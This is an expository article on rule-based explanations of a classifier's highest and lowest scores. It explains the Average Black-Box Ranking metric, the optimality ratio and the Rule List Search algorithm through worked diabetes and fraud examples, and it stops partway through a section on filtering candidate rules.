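# Rule-based explanations of a black-box classifier's highest and lowest scores

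## Model scores, their extremes and the rules that describe them

Rule-based explanation of extreme scores is part of explainable machine learning, which studies how to make the behaviour of statistical models understandable to people. The analyst records a trained classifier's inputs and outputs, then describes the cases with the highest or lowest scores in short if-then rules. For a model that predicts diabetes, one rule might be that if a patient has a body-mass index (BMI) above 30 and high blood pressure, the score is near the top. *Explaining Confident Black-Box Predictions* (Yao, Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method in detail, and the terms below mostly follow that paper.

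### Scores, thresholds, ranks and tails

A classifier sorts cases into classes. When there are two, one is called positive (the patient develops diabetes, the borrower defaults), and most classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1 that serves as the predicted probability of the positive class. Someone then picks a threshold, and every score at or above it counts as a yes. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the makers of the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, describes estimating the chance of rain tomorrow as a statistical problem and choosing whether to take an umbrella as a separate decision. The library's default threshold is 0.5, which its makers warn may not suit the task. For example, a doctor who would rather order ten needless tests than miss one case will set a lower threshold.

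Ordering all N cases by score gives each a rank, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest, with ties broken arbitrarily. A tail is a chosen share of the cases at one end of that order. Here are ten invented patients, with the scores that some diabetes model might give them:

| Rank | Score | Age | BMI | High blood pressure | Exercise (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 68 | 36 | yes | 5 |
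| 9 | 0.91 | 63 | 33 | yes | 10 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 55 | 37 | no | 15 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 44 | 32 | yes | 30 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 66 | 27 | yes | 10 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 41 | 31 | yes | 40 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 58 | 26 | no | 15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 35 | 31 | no | 25 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 47 | 24 | no | 45 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 29 | 22 | no | 60 |

The upper 30% tail contains the patients ranked 8, 9 and 10, and the lower 20% tail contains those ranked 1 and 2. Ranks do not show how far apart the scores are, which is 0.17 for ranks 8 and 9 but only 0.06 for ranks 9 and 10.

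A high rank also doesn't always mean a high score. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, give the example of a city where 5% of households have lead hazards and a model that selects homes where the rate is 30%. If the scores match those frequencies, the selected homes score around 0.3, so they are all classified as negative at the default threshold even though they are six times as likely as the average home to have lead hazards. Yao and colleagues call the top-ranked cases "confident" predictions, but that word fits common outcomes better than rare ones.

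### Black boxes and explanations after the fact

People can examine the inputs and outputs of a black-box model, but they largely can't understand the reasoning in between. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, count neural networks and random forests (models that combine many decision trees) among the examples. A model can be a black box because of its size, since a diagnostic network may contain millions of weighted parameters, or because its owner conceals how it works. The methods discussed here apply in either case because they need only a table of cases and their scores. An analyst can therefore treat even a fully readable model as a black box.

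An explanation is post-hoc if someone constructs it for a model that already exists. By contrast, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, call a model explainable by design if its reasons are visible from the start, as in a short decision tree. A post-hoc method is model-agnostic if it works on any type of model, and model-specific otherwise. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output, are model-specific because they require a model with gradients, such as a neural network. A procedure that learns rules from a table of scores is model-agnostic, so if a hospital replaced its random forest with a neural network, the analyst could run the same procedure on the new scores.

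### One prediction, the whole model, or a region

Explanations also differ in how much of the model's behaviour they cover. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) makes the usual distinction between global interpretability, where a person can follow the model's whole logic, and local interpretability, where a person can follow only the reasons for a single decision. A partial dependence plot is a global explanation that shows how the average prediction changes as one feature changes. SHAP gives local explanations by dividing the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features.

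Global and local explanations both have weaknesses, which Britton (2019) illustrates in *VINE* with a model of daily ridership in a bicycle-sharing scheme. The global statement that warm weather increases ridership may be false on days of pouring rain. The local statement that today's temperature of 75° added 60 riders does not show how temperature affects ridership on any other day, and nobody could realistically debug a model by reading ten such statements drawn from 100,000 records. Britton proposes a middle way, the regional explanation, which describes how the model treats a substantial subset of cases. For example, temperature raises ridership at weekends but matters less on weekdays. A method qualifies as regional if it uses an algorithm to find a region of the data where many points share a behaviour and describes that region succinctly, if it describes the shared behaviour itself,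 or both.

*ReasonX* (2026) uses "group explanations" for work on sub-populations of similar cases with the same prediction, also known as cohorts or profiles. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (2021) places subpopulations on a spectrum between local and global. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a simple model that approximates the black box well on some region of the input space. The explanation is global if the region is everything on which people mean to use the model and local if it is a ball of radius r around one case, but the definition also allows other regions.

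The tails are a third, slightly unusual kind of region because the model's outputs define them. The upper tail is the set of cases whose scores exceed some value, and the analyst does not know in advance which ages, weights and blood pressures those cases have. The cases may fall into separate groups. Some patients might score high because they are old and inactive, others because they are severely obese at 40. An explanation of the tail has to describe these cases by their features, in a language that can express several separate regions at once.

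### Conditions, rules, rule lists and checklists

Rules supply that language. The smallest piece is a condition, a test on one feature, made up of the feature, a comparison and a value: "BMI above 30". A rule joins conditions with AND, so that a case must pass all of them. Yao and colleagues offer several rules for a hypothetical diabetes model, two of which are enough here:

- BMI above 30 and high blood pressure
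- Age above 50 and BMI above 35

Of the ten patients, the first rule covers those ranked 10, 9, 7 and 5, so its support, the share of all cases it covers, is 0.4. The second rule covers those ranked 10 and 8, so its support is 0.2.

A rule list joins rules with OR, so it covers any case that satisfies at least one of them. The list made of these two rules covers the patients at ranks 10, 9, 8, 7 and 5. Its support is 0.5, not 0.6, because the patient at rank 10 satisfies both rules but counts once. The second rule adds the patient at rank 8, who has normal blood pressure and whom the first rule does not cover.

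A checklist consists of K conditions and a threshold t, and covers a case that meets at least t of them. This t is separate from the threshold on scores. Yao and colleagues give an example with K = 4 and t = 3, whose conditions are age above 60, BMI above 30, high blood pressure and exercise below 20. It covers the people ranked 10 and 9, who meet all four conditions, and the person ranked 6, who has a BMI of 27 but meets the other three. Its support is 0.3. As a rule list, the same checklist would need four rules of three conditions each. Guidotti and colleagues list checklists under an older name, m-of-n rules.

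From here on, "rule list" means several rules joined by OR. Many authors call this a rule set and use "rule list" for an ordered list in which the first matching rule decides. In an ordered list, the order can change the answer. Suppose the first rule is "if age is under 30, predict no" and the second is "if BMI is above 35, predict yes". A 25-year-old with a BMI of 38 gets a no, but would get a yes if the rules were swapped. When every rule points to the same class and OR joins them, as in the diabetes example, the order doesn't affect which cases the list covers. Yao and colleagues use the term both ways in one paper, for an OR of rules in their definitions and for an ordered list in their review of earlier classifiers.

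### Why anyone wants the extremes explained

The highest scores matter in practice because resources are scarce. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a mental-health outreach programme with staff to reach only 200 people at a time, and a team of housing inspectors who could visit around 300 buildings a month. In such settings the model is used to pick the top k cases, so the agency judges it by how many of those k are correct, and its accuracy over the whole population hardly matters. Health insurers and hospitals in the United States use scores in the same way to fill places in care programmes for patients with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a hospital system that automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and sent the details of those above the 55th to a primary care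 doctor for consideration.

According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, officials deciding whether to adopt such a model want to know what characterises the people it scores as high or low risk. One of their examples is a system that flags police officers at risk of misconduct. A senior officer can understand "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not "positive first principal component of arrest data", which is a reason to build explanations from conditions on familiar features. Amarasinghe and colleagues base this on their experience of over a hundred projects and of presenting such models to agencies, not on an experiment. A lender uses the lowest risk scores to find applicants to approve, and the same methods can explain those scores once the analyst swaps the two classes.

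Yao and colleagues also make a more technical argument against explanations that treat a model as a list of yes/no predictions. Such explanations don't distinguish a patient with a score of 51% from one with 99%, although the second might start preventive treatment and the first might need nothing yet. Among the ten patients, a threshold of 0.5 gives a yes for all three on the checklist, who score 0.97, 0.91 and 0.51, and for all three in the true upper tail, who score 0.97, 0.91 and 0.74. An algorithm that searched by yes/no predictions would therefore rate the two groups equally.

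The threshold also affects how good a rule appears. The rule "BMI above 30 and high blood pressure" covers patients with scores of 0.97, 0.91, 0.58 and 0.38. The share of them with a yes, which Yao and colleagues call the rule's consistency, is 100% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.6, even though the model and the rule stay the same. An analyst who keeps only rules above some minimum consistency will therefore report different rules at different thresholds, and may present the difference as a fact about the model. To avoid this, Yao and colleagues score a rule on the average rank of the cases it covers.

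This argument has limits. Choosing a tail also requires a threshold, such as the 97th percentile, but capacity often fixes it. An outreach team with 200 places, for example, does not have to debate where to cut. Where an organisation acts on a single fixed cut-off and treats everyone above it alike, explaining the yes/no decision explains what the organisation does, and the finer ordering adds little. Yao and colleagues also argue that confident predictions tend to be more accurate, but they make this claim about well-trained models, so someone has to check that the model in use is well trained.

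### Which cases, why, and whether rightly

A rule for the upper tail describes which cases score high. Readers can easily mistake it for an explanation of why the model scores them high, or for evidence of whether those scores are correct.

Suppose the diabetes model relies almost entirely on a record of past prescriptions, and patients with those prescriptions tend to be heavy and have high blood pressure. The rule about BMI and blood pressure would cover high-scoring patients very well, but changing a patient's recorded BMI would not change the score. Yao and colleagues write of understanding "why" a model makes confident predictions, but they define an explanation as a statement about the model's predictions on an interpretable subset of the data. Such a statement can be true regardless of how the model computed the scores. Critics raise this objection to post-hoc explanation in general,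 since it approximates the model's reasoning and does not reproduce it. Hatherley and colleagues concede the point but defend the practice on other grounds, including evidence that explanations can help people predict how a model's output will respond to a change in the input.

Comparing rules with scores cannot show whether the scores are right, because fidelity measures only how well an explanation agrees with the model's outputs, not with true outcomes. For the care-programme score, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This difference arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. A rule list could have described everyone above that percentile without error and still have described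 the wrong group of people to help.

Rules can still lead people to question whether to trust a score. Britton describes a study of pneumonia patients in which a rule-based model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and that asthmatic patients had done well because hospitals treated them aggressively. The rule made the pattern visible, but doctors needed medical knowledge to recognise it as a reason not to trust the score.

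## Scoring a rule by the ranks of the cases it covers

The diabetes checklist and the true upper tail looked equally good at a threshold of 0.5, but the checklist has a lower mean rank. It covers the patients ranked 10, 9 and 6, whose mean rank is 8.3, while the three patients in the tail have a mean rank of 9. Yao and colleagues base their measure of a rule's quality on the mean rank of the cases it covers.

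### Consistency and average rank

Computing a rule's consistency requires a threshold, which Yao and colleagues set on the ranks. At a threshold rank m, every case ranked m or higher counts as a yes, and the rule's consistency is the share of its covered cases that count as a yes. With N cases, there are N possible thresholds.

Average Black-Box Ranking (ABBR) is the mean rank of the covered cases divided by N. Like consistency, it depends only on which cases a description covers, so it applies to single rules, rule lists and checklists.

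The paper's example has 20 cases and a rule list that covers five of them, ranked 14, 15, 16, 18 and 20. The support is 5/20, or 0.25. The ranks add up to 83, so their mean is 16.6 and the ABBR is 16.6/20, or 0.83. The consistency of the same list depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold rank m | Covered cases ranked m or higher | Consistency at each m | Total for the row |
|---|---|---|---|
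| 1 to 14 | 5 | 5/5 | 14.0 |
| 15 | 4 | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 3 | 3/5 | 0.6 |
| 17 and 18 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.8 |
| 19 and 20 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.4 |

Consistency falls from 4/5 at m = 15 to 2/5 at m = 17 and 1/5 at m = 19, so moving the threshold by four places cuts it by three quarters. The last column adds up to 16.6, and dividing that by the 20 thresholds gives the ABBR, again 0.83.

This is true of any group of cases. A case with rank r counts as a yes at the thresholds 1, 2, and so on up to r, and as a no at every higher threshold, so it counts as a yes exactly r times. Suppose a rule covers n cases. Adding up the number of covered yes cases over all N thresholds gives each case's rank once, and the total is the sum of the covered ranks. Dividing by n turns the counts into consistencies, and dividing by N turns the sum into an average:

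(1/N) × [consistency(1) + … + consistency(N)] = (sum of covered ranks) / (n × N) = ABBR

Yao and colleagues prove the same result with a standard probability formula, in which the mean of a non-negative random quantity is the sum of the probabilities that it reaches each value.

A rule with a high ABBR agrees well with the model's yes predictions on average over all possible thresholds. A covered case just below an arbitrary threshold lowers the rule's score very little. Some evidence suggests that this helps in practice. Yao and colleagues found that, in five of six datasets, rules chosen for ABBR held up better on new data than rules chosen for consistency at one threshold.

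Researchers in subgroup discovery, a branch of data mining that looks for describable groups with unusual values, had already run into the same problem with thresholds. Lemmerich, Atzmueller and Puppe (2015), in *Fast Exhaustive Subgroup Discovery with Numerical Target Concepts*, give the example of an analyst who defines "older people" as those aged 70 or more. People in their sixties then don't count as old, so a group mostly aged around 60 looks the same as one mostly aged around 20.

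The average rank was also in use before Yao and colleagues named it ABBR and called it a novel metric. Pieters, Knobbe and Džeroski used the mean rank of a group as one of eight measures of its quality in *Subgroup Discovery in Ranked Data, with an Application to Gene Set Enrichment* (2010). They wanted to describe the top of a ranking without a sharp cut-off between the top and the rest. Their data were countries ranked by Olympic medals and genes ranked by involvement in a tumour, not cases ranked by a classifier's scores. Yao and colleagues add the application to black-box models, the link with consistency and a way of comparing a rule with the best one possible.

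### The ceiling, the baseline and the optimality ratio

An ABBR of 0.83 is hard to judge without knowing the maximum possible for a rule with the same support. A rule with support s covers s × N cases, and its ABBR is highest when those are the highest-ranked cases. Their ranks run from about (1 − s) × N to N, so the maximum ABBR is the middle of that range divided by N, or 1 − s/2. This is 0.95 at a support of 0.1, 0.90 at a support of 0.2, and 0.5 for a rule that covers every case. A group picked at random has an ABBR of about 0.5 on average, whatever its size.

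The optimality ratio places a rule between the two. It divides the rule's gain over a random group by the largest gain possible at that support:

Optimality ratio = (ABBR − 0.5) / (0.5 − s/2)

A ratio of 1 means the rule covers exactly the top cases, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative ratio means it tends to cover low-scoring cases. The same ABBR gives different ratios at different supports. For example, an ABBR of 0.86 gives a ratio of 0.36/0.45 = 0.8 at a support of 0.1, but 0.36/0.40 = 0.9 at a support of 0.2.

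The optimality ratio measures a rule's gain in ABBR over a random group as a share of the best possible gain, but it's easy to misread as a share of the best ABBR. The paper's abstract reports that rule lists came within 7.4% of the optimal ABBR, a figure Yao and colleagues obtained by subtracting an average optimality ratio of 0.926 from 1. At a support of 0.1, that ratio means an ABBR of about 0.917, which is only 3.5% below the ceiling of 0.95. Comparing gains is more demanding because even a useless rule has an ABBR of about 0.5.

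The formulas are slightly off when N is small. In the example with 20 cases, the best five have ranks 16 to 20 and a mean of 18, so the true ceiling is 0.90, while 1 − s/2 gives 0.875. The exact ceiling is 1 − s/2 + 1/(2N), and the exact baseline is 0.5 + 1/(2N), or 0.525 here. The correction cancels in the ratio's denominator but not in its numerator, so it lowers the example list's ratio from 0.33/0.375, or 0.88, to 0.305/0.375, or about 0.81. It also lowers the perfect group's ratio from an impossible 1.07 to 1. For 30,000 cases, the size of the larger datasets in the paper, the correction is negligible, at less than 0.00002.

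The corrected optimality ratio can also be computed from all pairs of one covered and one uncovered case. It is the share of pairs in which the covered case ranks higher, minus the share in which it ranks lower. In the example there are 5 × 15 = 75 pairs. The covered case ranks higher in 68 and lower in 7, which again gives a ratio of 61/75, or 0.81. A ratio of 0.9 means that the covered case ranks higher in 95% of pairs. Pieters and colleagues use the share of pairs in which the covered case ranks higher as another of their measures, called the area under the ROC curve. It equals 1 when the covered cases are exactly the top of the ranking.

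### Why the support has to be fixed

Neither support nor ABBR is enough on its own to judge a rule. A rule that covers only the top-ranked patient has an ABBR of 1 but describes one person, while a rule such as "age at least 0" has the greatest possible support but doesn't distinguish any patient from the rest. The highest possible ABBR also falls as support rises, so comparing the ABBR of two rules with different supports favours the one that covers fewer patients.

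Pieters and colleagues searched a ranking of about 12,000 genes for groups with a good average rank, and found that this measure strongly favored small groups. They set a minimum size of five genes, and the five best groups contained 5, 5, 7, 6 and 5 genes. By contrast, a measure that gives weight to size produced top groups of 111 to 1,105 genes.

Small groups can be useful. In the gene study, the large groups corresponded to themes such as cell division. Experts were often sceptical of these because they were already well known in cancer research. The small groups were more specific. The right size depends on the purpose, so it makes sense for the analyst to choose it openly. Lemmerich and colleagues survey measures that multiply a group's size by its deviation from the average, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give size.

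Yao and colleagues ask the user for a target support s, such as 0.1, and compare rule lists at that support. A list almost never covers exactly s × N cases, however, because each rule adds its cases in one lump. Even if it did so on one dataset, it would not on the next. They therefore interpolate, in four steps:

1. Put the rules in order and add them one at a time until the next rule would take the support above s.
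2. Keep all the cases covered so far.
3. Fill the remaining places with cases that the next rule newly covers. Any selection of them will do, and on average its mean rank is that of all the newly covered cases.
4. Take the weighted mean of the two mean ranks and divide by N. The weight of the first group is its support divided by s, and the newly covered cases get the rest.

For the ten diabetes patients, suppose the target support is 0.3, or three patients, and the first rule is "age above 50 and BMI above 35". It covers the patients ranked 10 and 8, so its support is 0.2 and their mean rank is 9. The second rule, "BMI above 30 and high blood pressure", covers three more patients, ranked 9, 7 and 5, with a mean rank of 7, and would raise the support to 0.5. The first group counts for two of the three patients needed and the second for one, so the interpolated ABBR is (2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 7)/10,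 or 0.83.

Swapping the two rules changes the interpolated ABBR, even though both lists cover the same five patients. The blood pressure rule now comes first and covers ranks 10, 9, 7 and 5, which is already more than the target, so the interpolated ABBR is the mean of those ranks divided by ten, or 0.775. A list has a better interpolated ABBR if its best rules come first.

If a rule list covers too few cases to fill the target, Yao and colleagues add a dummy rule that covers every case, which fills the remaining places with cases that no other rule covers. With only the age rule and the same target, the third place goes to one of the eight uncovered patients, whose mean rank is 4.6, and the interpolated ABBR drops to 0.75. This prevents a search from getting the best score with a list that covers only a few well-ranked cases.

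However, the interpolated figure usually doesn't describe any group that the rules can pick out. Applying both diabetes rules gives five patients with an ABBR of 0.78, while the interpolated figure is 0.83 for three patients. Using the interpolated value to compare lists is fair, but the plain support and ABBR of the finished list should appear next to it.

### The lowest scores

The arithmetic for the lower tail follows from turning the ranking upside down. A case with rank r gets the new rank N + 1 − r, so the lowest score now has rank N. Averaging over the covered cases and dividing by N gives

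ABBR after reversal = 1 + 1/N − ABBR

Among the ten patients, the condition "exercise above 40 minutes a day" covers exactly ranks 1 and 2. Its ABBR is 0.15, which becomes 1 + 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.95 after reversal, the ceiling for two cases out of ten. Finding the lowest ABBR is thus the same as finding the highest after reversal, so the ceiling and the optimality ratio still apply.

Yao and colleagues say that one can explain the other class by flipping the labels 0 and 1. This works for the measure, but they assume throughout that every rule predicts 1, and their experiments include no rules for the lowest scores. There is therefore no evidence yet on how well short rules describe those scores.

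Negating a rule for the highest scores doesn't produce a rule for the lowest. The patients who fail the rule "BMI above 30 and high blood pressure" have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and the patient ranked 8 has a score of 0.74. Negating an AND also gives an OR, in this case "BMI of 30 or less, or normal blood pressure", which covers a broad and mixed group. Finding a rule for the lowest scores requires a separate search, and its success depends on whether the low-scoring cases share a few features.

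Yao and colleagues break ties arbitrarily, which is harmless if few cases share any one score. A forest of 500 trees that each vote yes or no can give only 501 different scores, so ties are certain among 30,000 cases. If the cases are spread evenly across the scores, about 60 share each one, and the way ties are broken moves a rank by at most 0.2% of N. Arbitrary tie-breaking becomes a problem when many cases share the highest or lowest score, as they may at zero when the outcome is rare.

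Suppose a fraud model gives 400 of 1,000 payments a score of 0. The lowest tenth is then whichever 100 of those payments the sorting program puts first. A rule that covers those 100 has a reversed ABBR of 0.95, while a rule that covers the last 100 of the 400 has a reversed ABBR of 0.65, although the model gives both groups the same score. If the file lists payments in date order, a search could produce a rule that wrongly marks old payments as especially safe.

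Pieters and colleagues avoid this by giving tied cases the mean of the ranks they occupy. In their table of the 2010 Winter Olympics, China, Sweden and France won 11 medals each and took places 8, 9 and 10, so each gets rank 9. In the fraud example, all 400 payments would get rank 200.5, and any rule that covered only such payments would have a reversed ABBR of 0.80. The ceiling must also drop to 0.80, because no rule that covers a tenth of the payments can now score higher. With the usual ceiling of 0.95, a faultless rule would get an optimality ratio of about 0.67. It is probably more honest to describe all 400 tied payments as one group and set the target support to 0.4.

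### Thresholds that nobody would use

Averaging over all thresholds is an advantage only if all thresholds matter. In the example with 20 cases, 14 of the 20 thresholds give a consistency of 1 and account for most of the ABBR. None of those 14 thresholds would matter to someone who could treat only the top five cases.

Two groups can therefore have the same ABBR but differ in how many top cases they contain and how low their worst case ranks. Compare the paper's group, with ranks 14, 15, 16, 18 and 20, to an invented one with ranks 9, 17, 18, 19 and 20. Both sets of ranks add up to 83, which gives an ABBR of 0.83. The first group contains three of the top five cases and the second contains four, so the second has higher tail precision, which is the share of covered cases that lie in the tail. Someone who wants as many of the top five as possible will prefer it. But the second group also contains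 a case from the lower half of the ranking, so someone who wants to avoid low-ranked cases may prefer the first.

One remedy is to average consistency only over the thresholds in the tail. With m from 16 to 20, the paper's group averages 0.36 and the invented one averages 0.56, against a maximum of 0.60. Evaluators of predictive models have had a similar debate. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes the case for decision curve analysis, which plots the net benefit of acting on a model over a restricted range of thresholds. Proponents argue that this is more relevant to clinical decisions than scores that aggregate over all thresholds. But the same paper warns that attempts to use only part of the area under the ROC curve have not led to a clear interpretation in terms of decisions. A restricted version of ABBR may well have the same weakness, and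 it brings back a choice that ABBR was meant to remove.

The mean rank also penalises a large group heavily for a small portion of badly ranked members, so Pieters and colleagues proposed a measure based on the median rank. Their measure tends to favour large groups instead, and in the gene study its top five groups contained between 2,234 and 3,466 genes each.

### What ranks discard

The most serious objection to ABBR is that ranks don't reflect how high the scores are. If the top tenth of homes in the lead-hazard example score only around 0.3, a rule that covers exactly those homes still has an ABBR of 0.95 and an optimality ratio of 1. If a second model ranked the homes in the same order but gave the top tenth scores above 0.9, every rule would have the same ABBR for both models.

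Ranks also don't reflect the size of the gaps between scores. Pieters and colleagues warn that treating ranks as ordinary numbers imposes a distance that may be entirely artificial, because the difference between first and second place need not equal that between fifth and sixth. In a set of 1,000 cases, for example, 500 might have scores between 0.40 and 0.41 and take ranks 401 to 900, while the top 100 have scores from 0.41 to 0.99. If a rule swaps the case at rank 900 for the one at rank 401, the sum of its ranks falls by 499 for a difference in score of 0.01. If it swaps the case at rank 1,000 for the one at rank 901, the sum falls by only 99, although the score drops by 0.58. A search that maximises ABBR would therefore penalise the first swap more than the second.

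This matters less when people act on the order itself. Pieters and colleagues give the example of cycling, where the ranking decides the race even if a final sprint separates the riders by tiny margins. Likewise, if an outreach programme has 200 places, the person ranked 201st gets none, however small the gap. Using ranks instead of scores may also change the results very little. When Pieters and colleagues repeated their gene search with the underlying scores, they found mostly the same groups in a slightly different order, although they tested this on only one dataset and without a classifier.

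Another reason to use ranks rather than the mean score of the covered cases is that scores are often unreliable as probabilities. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the cases that it scores at about 0.8, about 80% are actually positive. According to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, many models are poorly calibrated, in different ways. In its example, a naive Bayes classifier pushes scores towards 0 and 1, while a random forest rarely gives a score close to either. A forest averages the scores of many trees, so it gives 0 only if every tree does, and when the score should be 0, any error by a tree raises the average. Yao and colleagues tested their method on random forests, so the highest scores in their experiments may have been too low. Such distortions would affect a rule based on mean scores but not one based on ranks, because ranks stay the same under any transformation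 that keeps the scores in strict order.

Only some recalibration methods strictly preserve the order of the scores. The sigmoid method does, because it passes the scores through a smooth S-shaped curve, so a hospital could use it to recalibrate its model without changing any rule's ABBR. The isotonic method fits a step function, which introduces ties, according to scikit-learn's documentation. A wide step at the top or bottom causes the same problem as the 400 tied payments.

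Ranks can be used whether or not the model's scores are calibrated, so they give no information about calibration. A high ABBR supports the claim that a rule finds the cases the model ranks highest, but an analyst would have to look at the actual scores before calling those cases confident predictions.

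## Building a rule list by mining and local search

With support fixed, ABBR can show which of two rule lists is better, but finding good lists requires a separate method. Checking every possibility is rarely practical because 100 conditions give up to 3.9 million rules of four conditions, and a pool of only 100 rules gives 75 million lists of five. Yao and colleagues' algorithm, Rule List Search, therefore first collects a pool of promising rules and then looks for a good combination of them.

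The user chooses the target support s, the maximum number of rules M and the maximum number of conditions per rule L. The algorithm then goes through four stages:

1. Mine the data for candidate rules.
2. Filter out candidates that are clearly worse than others.
3. Start with M of the remaining rules and try random swaps, looking for a higher interpolated ABBR at the target support.
4. Trim any rules that the target support makes unnecessary.

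Small values of M and L keep the explanation short but limit how good it can be. To reach a support of 0.2, three rules must each add 6.7% of the cases on average, while five rules need to add only 4% each. Smaller groups are more likely to consist entirely of high-ranked cases.

### Mining pairs of conditions

When L is 2, Yao and colleagues generate the candidates with WizWhy, a commercial program from Wizsoft, where two of the paper's four authors work. According to the Weizmann Institute's *A Data—Mining Approach Applied to Life Sciences*, WizWhy is designed to find all if-then rules that meet preset thresholds, including one for support. Rule List Search sets the minimum support at 0.02.

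Yao and colleagues say that WizWhy relies on the Apriori algorithm, which Agrawal and Srikant (1994) introduced in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* to find goods that shoppers often buy together. Adding a condition to a rule can remove cases but never add any. So if a rule has too little support, every longer rule that contains the same conditions does too, and Apriori can skip them all without counting their cases.

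For the ten diabetes patients, a minimum support of 0.3 means that a rule must cover at least three patients. The condition "BMI above 35" covers only two, so Apriori discards it and every rule that contains it. Each of the four conditions on the earlier checklist (age above 60, BMI above 30, high blood pressure and exercise below 20) covers at least three. Of their six pairs, only "age above 60 and BMI above 30" has too little support, with two patients. Two of the four possible rules with three conditions contain that pair, so Apriori drops them without counting the patients they cover. It counts the patients for the other two and keeps one, "age above 60, high blood pressure and exercise below 20", which covers the patients ranked 6, 9 and 10.

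The Wizsoft patent *Pattern recognition using generalized association rules* (Levin, Meidan and Cheskis) describes a similar procedure that builds each table of longer combinations from the table of shorter ones. Agrawal and Srikant had already shown that Apriori finds every combination with enough support, although the patent claims that earlier methods could not be relied on to find every rule. An analyst without WizWhy could therefore mine the same kind of pool with other software.

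This pruning works for support but not for ABBR, which can rise or fall when a rule gets longer. High blood pressure alone has an ABBR of 0.74 among the ten patients. Adding "BMI above 30" raises it to 0.775, but adding "exercise above 20" instead lowers it to 0.60. A poor rule can therefore become a good one when conditions are added. In Yao and colleagues' pseudo-code, WizWhy receives only the features and the minimum support, and the ranks are not used until the filter.

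With 100 conditions there are only 4,950 pairs, which a computer could check without pruning. The number of longer rules grows quickly, especially if a continuous feature such as BMI allows many cut-offs. Yao and colleagues consider an exhaustive search impractical beyond pairs.

### Mining longer rules from trees

When L is 3 or more, the algorithm takes the candidates from regression trees that it fits to the ranks. A regression tree splits the cases with one condition, then splits each resulting group with another, and so on. Each split uses the condition that most reduces the squared error, which is the sum of squared differences between each case's rank and the mean rank of its group.

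For the ten patients, the best first split is "BMI above 31", which separates ranks 7 to 10 from ranks 1 to 6 and reduces the squared error from 82.5 to 22.5. Within the group with BMI above 31, "age above 60" then separates ranks 9 and 10 from ranks 7 and 8. The groups at the ends of the branches are called leaves, and the path to a leaf can be read as a rule. The path "BMI above 31 and age above 60" covers exactly the top two patients, with an ABBR of 0.95.

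"Exercise below 15" would have made an equally good second split, but one tree can use only one of the two. Rule List Search therefore fits a random forest of 50 trees, each to a different random sample of the cases, so that different trees can pick different conditions. A tree of depth L has at most L conditions on each path and at most 2^L leaves, so with L = 4 the forest yields up to 800 rules. The black boxes in the paper's experiments are also random forests, but this forest is separate and predicts the black box's ranking, not whether patients develop diabetes.

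Every leaf must contain at least 2% of the cases, or 600 in a set of 30,000. This prevents rules that cover only a handful of patients, but the minimum is coarse for very small tails. For example, a hospital system that enrols patients above the 97th percentile needs to explain 3% of its cases, but two rules that don't overlap would cover at least 4%. An analyst could lower the minimum, but the mean rank of a smaller group is less likely to stay similar on new data.

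Squared error also gives the same weight to every part of the ranking. Some splits separate the lowest cases from the middle ones, which helps to describe the lowest scores but not the highest. Reversing the ranks leaves every squared error unchanged, so the same trees can supply candidates for both tails, and only the filtering and search need to be repeated.

A more serious weakness is that the fitting procedure chooses each split without looking ahead, so it can miss conditions that matter only in combination. Suppose a fraud model gives high scores to payments where the card is foreign and the delivery address domestic, or the reverse. Suppose also that each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the payments, and that the mismatched ones fill the top half of the ranking. Foreign and domestic cards then both have a mean rank in the middle, as do foreign and domestic addresses,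 so splitting on either the card or the address doesn't reduce the squared error. The trees might therefore never use either condition, while an exhaustive search of pairs would find "foreign card and domestic address", with a support of 0.25 and an ABBR of about 0.75.

Real data are seldom so evenly balanced, and random sampling may lead a tree to the right split by chance. But some evidence suggests that greedy choices give worse results. *Association discovery* describes a method that builds a predictor by adding one rule at a time. Across a wide range of common benchmark problems, finding the best possible rule at each step consistently gave better predictions than growing rules greedily. Those experiments measured prediction rather than explanation, so they don't show how much Rule List Search loses by choosing greedily. An analyst who wants long rules could guard against the problem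 with little extra effort by adding the exhaustively mined pairs to the pool.

### Filtering the candidates

Many of the mined rules describe cases in the middle or at the bottom of the ranking. The filter drops a rule if another has higher support and more than 1.1 times its ABBR. For example, a rule with a support of 0.07 and an ABBR of 0.902 eliminates every rule with lower support and an ABBR below 0.82.

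A rule is Pareto optimal if no other rule beats it on both measures. The factor of 1.1 makes the filter more lenient than a test for Pareto optimality. A rule with a support of 0.05 and an ABBR of 0.85 would survive the comparison above, although it is worse on both measures. The filter also cannot remove any rule with an ABBR above 0.91, because the other rule would need an ABBR above 1. The pool may therefore contain many near-copies of the same excellent rule.

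Yao and colleagues justify the filter with the intuition that good lists consist of individually good rules. This overlooks overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, a target support of 0.1, and three candidates:

| Rule | Patients covered | Overlap with rule A | ABBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | – | 0.95 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 0.94 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0.85 |

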